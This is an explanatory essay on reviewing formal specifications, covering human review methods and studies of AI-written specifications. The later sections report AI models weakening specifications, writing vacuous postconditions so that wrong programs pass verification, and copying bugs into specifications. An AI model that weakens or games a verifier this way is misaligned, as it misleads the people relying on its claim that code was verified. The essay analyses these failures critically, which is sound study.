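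Proving that a routine is correct tests only the parts of another routine's specification that the proof relies on. If the specification of `Sort` requires it to keep the same *set* of values but lets it drop repeats, `Smallest` is still correct, because dropping a second 2 doesn't change the smallest number. Trying to prove a routine that computes the median, for example, would expose the error.

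The best-developed example is the formal definition of the C programming language. According to the DeepSpec (2016) slides, the CompCert compiler has to implement the definition, while a logic for verifying C programs and the CertiKOS operating system kernel both rely on it. DeepSpec notes that CertiKOS may need features from the definition that CompCert does not provide, which neither team would discover by working alone. Someone could have found IronFleet's missing guarantee in the same way, by trying to prove that a payment service built on IronFleet never pays a bill twice.

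### A second author

Two people can also write specifications separately from the same request, then have a tool try to prove them equivalent. The proof also succeeds if both people make the same mistake, so the method's value depends on how often that happens.

The best evidence comes from programs, which engineers have tried to make safer by having several teams each write a version and letting a majority vote decide each output. They had seen redundancy work in hardware, where spare parts wear out at different times. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy won't necessarily work as well for software, whose faults come from its design.

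In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million tests. The individual versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as many as would be expected from their separate failure rates if the failures were independent.

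Supporters of voting criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, statistical independence. Their result shows that one can't estimate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

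Versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never speak to one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each version fails only on a random half of the hard inputs. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. People who write or read specifications also find the same things hard. About half of the 57 logic students in the LTL survey made the same mistake about "until", so if you picked two of them at random, both would have made it about a quarter of the time.

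Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when that specification is wrong. Two people who write separate specifications also work from one request, and if it is ambiguous, they may both misread it in the same way.

Suppose two authors each formalise the same 1,000 requests and each gets 28% wrong, the error rate of the researchers who wrote LTL formulas in 2021. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 78 requests. Now suppose the wording of 100 requests makes everyone misread them in the same way, and each author independently gets 20% of the other 900 wrong. Each author still gets 280 wrong (100 + 180), but both are wrong on about 136: the 100 misleading requests and 36 others (900 × 0.2 × 0.2).

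The number 100 is invented, but the table shows what any such group of requests does as the number of authors grows. It gives the most errors that could go unnoticed, on the pessimistic assumption that authors who are wrong about the same request always write the same wrong specification:

| Authors | All errors independent | 100 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 |
| 2 | 78 | 136 |
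| 3 | 22 | 107 |
| 4 | 6 | 101 |

With independent errors, each new author removes almost three quarters of the remaining errors. With the misleading requests, the second author still exposes at least half of the first author's errors, which may well justify the extra work. The fourth author exposes hardly any, and the total stays at 100 or more however many authors are added.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it might seem. In the second case, the two authors write equivalent specifications for about 700 requests, and between 15% and 19% of those specifications are wrong. For the other 300 or so, someone has to ask the people who made each request what they meant, because the comparison doesn't show which author was right, and sometimes neither was.

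Two specifications are less likely to share a misreading if their authors work from different sources. One author might use the written request and the other might use examples supplied by the program's future users. If both are told only to "remove duplicates", they may well both keep one copy of each number. An example in which a user turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4] shows that every copy of a repeated number should be removed. Using different sources matters even more when one AI system writes both specifications, because switching to another formal language doesn't change how the system read the request.

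## How people review specifications and models

When two specifications disagree, someone still has to read them and decide what they should specify. The capture-the-flag experiments showed that people who read formulas on their own tend to approve them too readily, so most review methods give each reader a specific task.

### Inspection

Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes a method that IBM used for program designs and code. An *inspection* team usually has four members:

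- The *moderator* runs the meeting and later checks that the authors have dealt with every error. This should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project.
- The *designer* produced the design.
- The *coder* has to turn it into a program.
- The *tester* has to test the result.

After an introduction, each member studies the documents alone. The team then meets for at most two hours. One member, usually the coder, acts as the "reader" and explains the design in his own words, covering every branch at least once. When another member points out an error, the moderator writes it down and the reader goes on. The team leaves the search for solutions until later because Fagan thought that a team works best with one aim at a time.

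The same procedure can work for a formula. Suppose an author wants a red light to go off one step after it comes on, every time, and writes `Red => next(not Red)`. A reader who says "if red, then next not red" only repeats the symbols, but if the reader says "if the light is on when the system starts, it is off a step later", the others can object that the rule should apply at all times. However, a reader who misunderstands the formula in the same way as its author will describe what the author wanted, so nobody will object.

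Fagan reports that later testing at IBM found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in an inspected sample of code than in a sample that had gone through *walk-throughs*, less formal meetings led by the author. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program found 38 of the 46 errors per thousand statements, or 82%. About half of these were logic errors, mostly omissions. Nobody found another error in the acceptance test or in six months of use. The 82% is a share of the known errors, so the true figure is lower if any remained.

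Fagan's teams also used checklists with questions such as "Are all constants defined?" A tired reviewer can answer "yes" to that without looking.

### Questions that people can't answer without the document

Parnas and Weiss worked on an experimental rewrite of the flight software for the US Navy's A-7E aircraft. In *Active Design Reviews* (1985), they wrote that reviewers in a conventional review receive a huge pile of documents and then attend a large meeting, where anyone who is unsure or intimidated can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. In an *active design review*, the designers instead ask the reviewers questions. The reviewers have to study the document to answer them and may have to defend their answers afterwards.

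Here is the specification of a routine that takes money out of a bank account:

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (newBalance: int)
  requires amount <= balance
  ensures newBalance == balance - amount
```

"Is the precondition correct?" is a passive question. A reviewer may think of a customer who tries to withdraw more than her balance, see that the precondition excludes this, and say yes. An active version is "If the balance is 100, what are the largest and smallest amounts the precondition allows, and what is the new balance in each case?" The largest is 100, which leaves 0. There is no smallest, because the precondition allows every negative number, and "withdrawing" −50 raises the balance to 150. A reviewer who works out the answer has found the missing condition `amount > 0`.

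Another active question is "Which withdrawals does the bank permit that this precondition excludes?" Someone who knows the bank's overdraft rules might be able to answer it, but the programmer might not. Parnas and Weiss therefore gave different questions to different people. Experts on the aircraft's devices, who did not need to be programmers, judged whether the design's assumptions would also hold for any likely replacement device. Avionics programmers compared the assumptions with the functions. Parnas and Weiss thought it might even help if these programmers did not know the devices, presumably because they could not then fill gaps in the document from memory.

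This only works if the designers have written down their assumptions. One A-7 routine, INMODE, reports whether the system is in a given mode. Its documentation lists the assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. Without that assumption, a reviewer should ask what INMODE returns halfway through a change.

Reviewers may overlook whatever a questionnaire doesn't ask about, so Parnas and Weiss asked a few people to review the design as a whole. Choosing the right questions is also hard, because an author who thinks to ask what the smallest withdrawal is has almost found the error already. Stock questions about the largest, smallest, empty and repeated cases help because the author can ask them without suspecting an error.

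### Tables

The A-7 project also changed the form of the specification to make errors easier to see. In the simplest kind of *tabular specification*, each row gives a condition and the output required when that condition holds. If the conditions are c₁, c₂ and so on, a table should pass two checks:

- *Coverage*: at least one row applies in every situation, so c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … is always true.
- *Disjointness*: no two rows apply at once, so cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is always false for any two different rows.

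Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, use the example of a system that adds coolant to a nuclear reactor when the water pressure falls too low, unless an operator has blocked it with a switch. Their tables have a different layout but obey the same rules. Here is a faulty table for a system of this kind, with pressure in whole units:

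| Row | Condition | Coolant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressure below 900 | on |
| 2 | pressure below 900 and Block switch on | off |
| 3 | pressure above 900 | off |

Four situations are enough to show what is wrong:

| Pressure | Block switch | Rows that apply | Coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | off | 1 | on |
| 850 | on | 1 and 2 | both on and off |
| 900 | either | none | not specified |
| 950 | either | 3 | off |

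Rows 1 and 2 overlap. Code that tests the rows from top to bottom and stops at the first match will add coolant even though the operator has blocked it, while code that starts from the bottom will not. The table also has a gap at exactly 900.

Adding "and Block switch off" to row 1 removes the overlap, and changing row 3 to "pressure 900 or above" closes the gap. Rows 1 and 2 now cover every pressure below 900, one for each switch position, and row 3 covers the rest. A tool can confirm that the rows have no overlaps or gaps, but it would also pass the table if "on" and "off" were swapped in every row. Only someone who knows the reactor can decide whether the coolant should be on at 900.

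### What two review teams missed

Heitmeyer and colleagues ran a consistency checker on a revised version of the A-7 requirements. Two teams had already reviewed this document carefully. One consisted of computer scientists from the Naval Research Laboratory, including Labaw, and the other of engineers who maintained the aircraft's software. The checker took just over four minutes:

| Tables | Rows | Checks | Errors reported |
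|---|---|---|---|
| 36 tables of conditions | 98 | coverage and disjointness | 19, of which 17 were real |
| 3 tables of changes between modes | 700 | disjointness | 57 overlaps, a few of them probably harmless |

All 17 real errors in the first group were missing cases. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reader can find an overlap by comparing entries in the table, but can find a missing case only by knowing every value a variable can take. The A-7 document often listed those values on another page, and in several cases did not list them at all.

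Most of the 17 gaps the reviewers missed were related, because forgetting one value of a variable can leave a gap in every table that uses it. Nine arose because tables ignored the third possible value of a single variable. Three more arose when the revised document described the aircraft's steering with four values instead of three and nobody updated some of the tables.

The 57 overlaps were in much larger tables, one of them more than 14 pages long. In one case, the same event could move the navigation system into either of two modes. The checker compared 4,319 pairs of rows to find these overlaps, and a person would be unlikely to do that carefully. A few of the overlaps may be harmless because the events involved can't occur in practice, which the tool could not determine.

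It did not check the tables of mode changes for gaps, because in this notation an event that isn't listed in a table changes nothing. If an author forgets a row, the specification therefore requires the system to stay in its current mode. A reviewer has to know that the mode should change to find that mistake.

Inspecting the tables for the shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada cost millions of dollars, according to *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005). Heitmeyer and colleagues cite Parnas's observation that the reviewers spent so much energy checking simple properties that it distracted them from questions of safety. They argue that tools should take over such checks so that people can concentrate on harder ones.

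### TCAS II and its readers

The TCAS II system warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. By 1990 its official description, a mixture of English and pseudocode, had needed repeated revision. A committee from industry and government began a new specification in English, while researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tried a formal one. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes how the committee then abandoned its own version and adopted the formal one.

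They designed the notation with constant criticism from pilots, airlines, manufacturers and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most of these reviewers were not computer scientists. One result was the *AND/OR table*, which replaces a long logical formula. The spoiler rule from the Warsaw accident would look like this:

| Signal | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left shock absorber compressed | T | · |
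| Right shock absorber compressed | T | · |
| Left wheels faster than 72 knots | · | T |
| Right wheels faster than 72 knots | · | T |

In the table, T means the signal must be true, F would mean it must be false, and a dot means its value doesn't matter. The rule is satisfied if all the entries in at least one column match. A pilot can check the table against a landing on one leg, in which only the second signal is true, and see that neither column matches.

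Leveson and colleagues also kept the software's internal design out of the specification. They reasoned that an expert compares the text with a mental picture of aircraft and pilots, and every programming detail makes that comparison harder. They report that experts on TCAS who knew little or nothing about computers could read the model and find errors in it, but they don't say how many errors or how serious. The document was still about 400 pages long, according to the University of Washington's *TCAS specification* slides. As with the A-7, an automatic checker later found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

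Experience with TCAS II also showed which features of the notation led to mistakes. In *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson (2000) identifies one such feature, the signals that one part of the model broadcasts internally to the others. She removed these signals from her next language.

She was more concerned about what a specification leaves out. She cited experiments in which people given an incomplete diagram to help them solve a problem did worse than people given no diagram. Even experts failed to use information that the diagram omitted. A clear and well-organised specification may therefore make its omissions harder to notice.

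Leveson and her colleagues compiled a list of criteria for specifications to meet, which had grown from 26 to about 60 by 2000. One is that the specification must define what happens if no input arrives for a given time. Others concern starting up and shutting down. Leveson says that most accidents happen at these times or during changes between operating modes, such as from normal to abnormal operation. Engineers told her that the criteria were very useful but difficult to apply as a checklist, so she tried to build them into the specification language.

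### Reviewing a model that runs

A team with an executable model can step through it with someone who knows the job but not formal logic, and ask them what must never happen. A security guard watching the Tokeneer door might say, "Nobody gets in if the station has just rejected their card." Tokeneer's security properties don't include this rule, but the team can add it and have a model checker search for violations.

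The team should also read its environment assumptions aloud and ask how each could be false, for example whether staff could accidentally follow one another in.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how Amazon's teams began writing TLA+ specifications of their cloud services in 2011. The teams first ask what needs to go right, whereas reviewers in ordinary design reviews tend to ask what might go wrong, which limits them to problems they can imagine. The teams write down what the system must never do and what it must eventually do, then the assumptions it relies on, and then every event it has to survive, including crashes, network faults and actions by human operators. A model checker searches combinations of these events for violations of the requirements.

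In the database service DynamoDB, a model checker found a fault that could lose data. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed the fault, and the shortest sequence that led to it had 35 steps. But a model checker can only test the properties people write. Newcombe and colleagues also report that the team missed a fault that could stop an algorithm from making progress, because it had not checked for progress.

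Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) that many Amazon teams now use P, a language that describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. Amazon's programmers already think of their services this way, so more of them can read and criticise a model. A companion tool compares the logs of running systems with the P specification, much as Microsoft's engineers did with CCF.

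### Which practices have been tested

*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment in which 48 graduate students looked for faults in tabular requirements specifications like those of the A-7. Some students had no set method, some had a checklist, and others had a *scenario*, a procedure with questions aimed at one class of fault. The students with scenarios found more faults than the others, and those with checklists did no better than those without a method.

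This supports Parnas and Weiss's idea of giving each reviewer specific questions, although it did not test their whole procedure. It also agrees with a rule of thumb that the University of Washington's *Active design reviews* slides credit to the software engineers Boehm and Basili. According to the rule, reviews in which each reader takes a particular perspective catch 35% more defects than undirected reviews. But requiring another active task, drawing plans before judging a formula, did not significantly improve people's accuracy in the second capture-the-flag experiment. The results may differ because the volunteers chose their own plans, whereas a scenario directs readers to places where faults are likely.

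Porter and his colleagues also found that team meetings brought no net gain. The teams discovered some new faults when they met, but failed to record about as many that individual members had already found. But Fagan reported that inspectors found most errors in the meeting. His inspectors prepared mainly to understand the design, while Porter's students had already searched for faults before they met, so they had fewer left to find.

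The evidence for the other practices comes mostly from people who invented or adopted them. Parnas and Weiss say they found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but give no counts. Amazon's accounts describe successes chosen by engineers who favour the method. The A-7 study has exact figures, but the tool ran only after the human reviewers had finished, so the figures cover the errors they missed and not the ones they had found, some of which no tool could have detected. Leveson wrote in 2000 that the common belief that using a formal language exposes flaws in requirements had "never been validated experimentally".

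A team can measure how well its reviews catch mistakes by planting some in a specification. If reviewers find six of ten planted mistakes, they have caught 60% of errors of that kind. The figure will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to find than real ones. This is likely if the planted mistakes are all typing errors, such as `<` for `<=`, and the real ones are missing requirements.

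## Errors in specifications written by AI

A reviewer can ask a human author what a specification was supposed to require. When an AI system writes part of the text, the errors to expect depend on which part. Take the ambiguous request "remove duplicates" again, and suppose the person who made it wants every copy of a repeated number removed:

- *A person writes the specification and AI writes the program.* The specification requires every copy to go, so a program that keeps one fails verification.
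- *AI writes both.* If the AI misreads the request, its specification and its program will probably both keep one copy, and verification succeeds.
- *AI derives the specification from existing code.* If the code keeps one copy, the AI may write a specification that requires this, and verification succeeds again.

Each arrangement removes a safeguard that exists when different people write the specification and the program:

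| Arrangement | Safeguard lost |
|---|---|
| A person writes the specification, AI the program | a human programmer who may notice that the specification is wrong |
| AI writes both | two separate readings of the request |
| AI derives the specification from code | a source for the specification other than the code |

Human programmers can make up for gaps in a specification. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to handle repeated requests, but its programmers made it do so anyway. An AI that only has to satisfy the verifier may do no more than the specification requires. If the postcondition for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, the AI could write a function that always returns an empty list.

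### When a person supplies the specification

A specification written by a person is a safeguard only if the AI does not change it. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI leaves such specifications unchanged. VeriFast is a verifier for C programs that tracks which parts of memory each function may use. It usually needs many hints inside the code, as well as a precondition and a postcondition.

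Fan and colleagues took 303 functions without their hints and gave them to three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They asked for versions that VeriFast would accept. Each function came with one of three descriptions of what it should do: English comments, a formal precondition and postcondition, or formal conditions with extra details that the proof needs. The models could change anything, including the conditions. At least two researchers then compared the conditions in each output with the original description:

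| Description supplied | Outputs | Weakened | Strengthened | Changed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 909 | 114 | 103 | 43 |
| Formal | 909 | 2 | 25 | 23 |
| Formal, with extra details | 909 | 0 | 18 | 24 |

The three models tested weakened a formal specification only twice in 1,818 outputs, but when they had to write the conditions from English, about one output in eight was weaker than the description. The one-in-eight figure is rough because the researchers initially disagreed about more than 275 of the English cases, mostly due to ambiguous wording. Newer models have since replaced all three.

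VeriFast accepted 31% of the outputs. Fan and colleagues examined 354 of the failures and attributed 94% of the errors, such as bad syntax or a missing hint, to poor knowledge of the verifier and 6% to faulty logic. These errors all stopped a proof, so the count would rarely include postconditions that are too weak, which make a proof easier.

A tool can protect a person's specification by rejecting any output that changes it. But some programs can't pass verification until somebody strengthens the specification or edits the code, and the tool would block those changes too.

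### When AI writes both

If the AI also chooses the specification, it may choose one that requires very little. Dafny accepts this routine, which is meant to find the largest number in a list:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The routine returns 0 for the list [5,3,7]. It has no postcondition, so Dafny checks only that it finishes and does nothing illegal, such as reading past the end of the list. Adding `ensures m >= 0` would not help, because 0 satisfies that too.

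Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in a method that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025. In this method, a model writes a Dafny program, repairs it until the verifier accepts it, and translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of programming problems, generating ten programs per problem. The smallest collection, HumanEval, has 164 short problems.

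| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that names a definition from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

94.7% of the "verified" HumanEval programs had no postcondition. The example in Li's prompt has none either. It contains tests, which Dafny assumes during verification will succeed and checks only when the program runs. Claude copied that form, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would leave out a postcondition if someone asked for one.

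The last row of the table should be read with more caution because the check behind it looks for a name that the specification file defines. It rejects a good postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, which needs no such name, and accepts a named definition that is always true.

Most of the programs worked anyway. Of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, 1,519 passed the collection's own tests, but only 1,270 passed a more thorough set. Dafny had accepted 1,625 programs (99.1%), so at least 355 accepted programs, more than a fifth, did not pass the thorough tests. The verification rate was therefore well above the share of programs that were correct.

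### Verified programs that fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that makes AI write a specification. One AI agent writes Dafny definitions of what a correct answer is, another writes the program, and a third works on the proof. They estimate that about 27% of the verified components in an early version never referred to those definitions, but say this figure still needs checking against the original records. In one case the AI had defined the correct result but required only that the program's result be at least 0, so a program that always returned 0 passed.

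They changed the system to reject such components and tested it on two collections of problems in Rust:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

If a proof is valid and a test is right, a verified program can fail the test only when the specification permits the wrong output or excludes the input. But the hidden tests ran a Rust translation of the verified Dafny code, with some extra code around it. Mistakes in the translation, the extra code or the tests could also cause a failure, and Vempaty and colleagues did not trace each failure to its cause. The figures are therefore only an upper limit on the share of these programs in which the tests revealed a specification error.

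A program can pass its tests and still have a faulty specification. The 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests went through further checks, including Post2Exe, which runs the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 passed them all. So in most cases where the AI wrote a working program, the specification it wrote with it was apparently wrong in some way. As with IronFleet, the danger is in later versions of the programs.

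### When AI starts from existing code

Many teams have code but no specification, and want an AI to write one. If the AI has only the code, it cannot tell a bug from intended behavior. Giving it the original requirement as well should help, but the code can still mislead it.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,403 short C programs that people had written for 500 programming contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The researchers gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro a problem description and one program, without saying whether the program was correct. Each model wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for C, and the verifier Frama-C checked the program against it.

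For a wrong program, a faithful specification must make verification *fail*. Some specifications let wrong programs pass because they were too weak. Others were *misled*, meaning that they followed the program's mistake instead of the description:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Misled | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25%) | 33 of 903 (4%) | 27 | 6 |
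| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (16%) | 69 of 903 (8%) | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (15%) | 83 of 903 (9%) | 48 | 35 |

The totals are more reliable than the split between the last two columns. An automatic test sorted the specifications by running the faulty program and checking whether it violated them, which makes it hard to tell a copied mistake from a missing requirement. The test's labels agreed only moderately with human labels, but when people sorted 150 specifications, they also called more of them misled (48) than too weak (27).

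How reliable a pass is depends on how many programs are wrong to begin with. If 100 out of 1,000 programs are wrong, GPT-5.5's specifications would pass about 227 correct programs and 4 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of the programs that pass would be wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications would pass about 131 correct programs and 9 wrong ones, so about 6.5% would be wrong, which is not much better than the original 10%.

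Most wrong programs failed verification, but often for reasons other than their bugs, such as a specification that had a syntax error, misstated the problem or was too hard to prove. Wang and colleagues could confirm a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, because 303 of its specifications were too complex for them to classify. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

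### Why copied specifications look better

In one contest problem, a program must compute the number of cells in the nth diamond of a sequence. The first diamond is a single cell, and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the previous diamond. The numbers are 1, 5, 13 and so on, so a correct program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1.

Given only this program, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C immediately proved that the program met it. When GPT-5.5 was also given the description, it wrote a postcondition that builds the number up one diamond at a time, as the description does. Frama-C could not prove that the program met this postcondition, because the proof requires induction.

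The specification that failed is the more useful of the two. If the programmer had mistakenly typed 2n(n + 1) + 1, the program would have returned 5 for the first diamond, and a postcondition copied from that code would have contained the same mistake and passed.

Across the three models, 23% of specifications for correct programs passed verification when the models saw only the code. The pass rate was 18% when they also saw a description of what the program is for, and 9% when they saw the description but only the function's name and inputs from the code. A team that judged the models by pass rate would conclude that they do best without the description.

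Tools that repair specifications can make this worse. Many of them send the verifier's error messages back to the model until verification succeeds. When the code is wrong, a failure may be the right result, and the repair can change the specification to match the bug. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the model write its conditions from the description before it saw the code. An AI judge could then stop the repairs even if verification was still failing. Together these steps raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, however, the repairs reduced the number of such programs from 256 to 251.

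Asking the model whether a program was correct worked better than having it write a formal specification. On 557 of the programs, Wang and colleagues used HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons through the code in ordinary language and then decides whether it meets the description. GPT-5.5 approved 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the wrong ones. On the full set, its formal specifications had let through slightly fewer wrong programs but failed to confirm three quarters of the correct ones.

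### A comparison with human authors

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, compared specifications written by AI with ones written by people. Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving wrote specifications in Rocq (a proof assistant formerly called Coq) for all 164 HumanEval problems and reviewed one another's work. Six models wrote their own from the problem descriptions and correct programs.

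A specification passed if Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models at finding proofs, could prove that it accepted every correct output in a test suite, which averaged 756 tests per problem, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten incorrect outputs. AI specifications passed for 59 problems and human ones for 50.

This result does not show that the AI systems wrote better specifications. The 59 successes are combined across six models, and the best single model had 46. More importantly, a correct specification fails if Gemini can't find the proofs. The human specifications had gone through expert review, so it is unlikely that 114 of them were wrong. The result may partly measure how easily Gemini could work with each specification.

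The second part of the test required specifications to reject incorrect outputs. Every AI specification that passed the first part, on correct outputs, also passed the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that simple problems may leave little room for a specification to be too weak. But Gemini could also skip the proof by declaring that the specification rejected an incorrect output, and if it was wrong, the mistake counted in the specification's favour.

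For 29 problems, both the AI and the human specification met the standard. Gemini proved nine of these pairs equivalent. For three more, it proved only one direction, and the researchers confirmed equivalence by hand. Whether the other 17 pairs are equivalent is unknown. Because all the programs in the study were correct, it could not show whether the models would have copied a bug into a specification.

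### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

An AI system may translate both a theorem and its proof into Lean. In 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The result is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which mathematicians call *blow-up*. Whether flows in three dimensions always stay smooth is one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI released a paper for human readers, along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

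Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the paper with the code, partly with ChatGPT's help, and found lemmas that don't match. One is about undoing a derivative. Given a smooth function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), let φ be the function with average zero whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions of the lemma limit φ as follows, where C and K depend on m but not on F:

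- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The paper bounds φ using four more derivatives of F than of φ, while the Lean version uses five more. The Lean version is weaker because ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ is at least as large as ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ and may be much larger.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both split F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Undoing the derivative can enlarge wave k by a factor proportional to 1 + |k|. Controlling each extra derivative of F shrinks the limit on that wave by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, one factor cancels the enlargement and three remain, so wave k contributes at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the sum over all waves is finite for any power above 2, so three is enough. The Lean proof uses a ready-made lemma that leaves a fourth power, so it needs a fifth derivative.

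The paper's calculation looks sound, and F has derivatives of every order, so a bound that uses five of them is still finite. But Lean has not checked the paper's four-derivative bound, so a mathematician who wants to use that bound elsewhere can't rely on the Lean code.

A second pair of bounds differs more. Both limit the effect of pressure in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and it is proved differently. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

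### What the mismatches mean for the theorem

Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of how such mismatches arise. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This proof would pass a test that checks only whether Lean accepts it, even though it is not the argument ChatGPT was asked to write.

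So the Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but someone who took it as a check on the original argument would believe a false factorisation. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's proof. Lean checks that the final formal statement follows from the axioms, and the lemmas only need to be sufficient for that proof, so a lemma with five derivatives instead of four doesn't weaken the conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they argue that its written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

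A reader who only wants to know whether blow-up occurs can ignore the mismatched lemmas, but needs to check that the final statement, together with every definition it uses, expresses what mathematicians mean by blow-up.

A mistake in a statement is more serious than one in a lemma's proof, because Lean then certifies the wrong theorem. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon objected. One said he could not find a single accurate statement in a book where Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised. Another said that in the algebraic geometry folder, the results the AI had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Each of these readers was judging only part of the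 collection.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They claim that this is even harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program eventually stops. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

In their example, a textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ). It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

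The algebra is trivial, but N may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no n qualifies and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the passage when this happens.

To do that for every polynomial, the translator would have to decide whether any n leaves the equation without a solution. Even for a single n, this is as hard as the halting problem, because for any computer program one can construct an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. A translator who could settle each n would still have to try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the search would never end if N doesn't exist. Results in the theory of computation show that no shortcut works for every polynomial. Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions to obtain even harder problems, with no limit on how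 hard they can get.

Bastounis and colleagues' mathematics is sound, but their conclusion depends on what they count as translation. A translator doesn't need to know whether a statement is true. Mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem precisely for centuries before anyone proved it. Similarly, a translator could render the textbook passage as "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", or as two claims, one that N exists and one about r. Neither version requires finding out whether N exists. Lean would accept a proof of the first version, and the claim that N exists would remain open until somebody proved it. They require the translator to settle that claim first, which tests whether the textbook's author was right as well as what the author meant.

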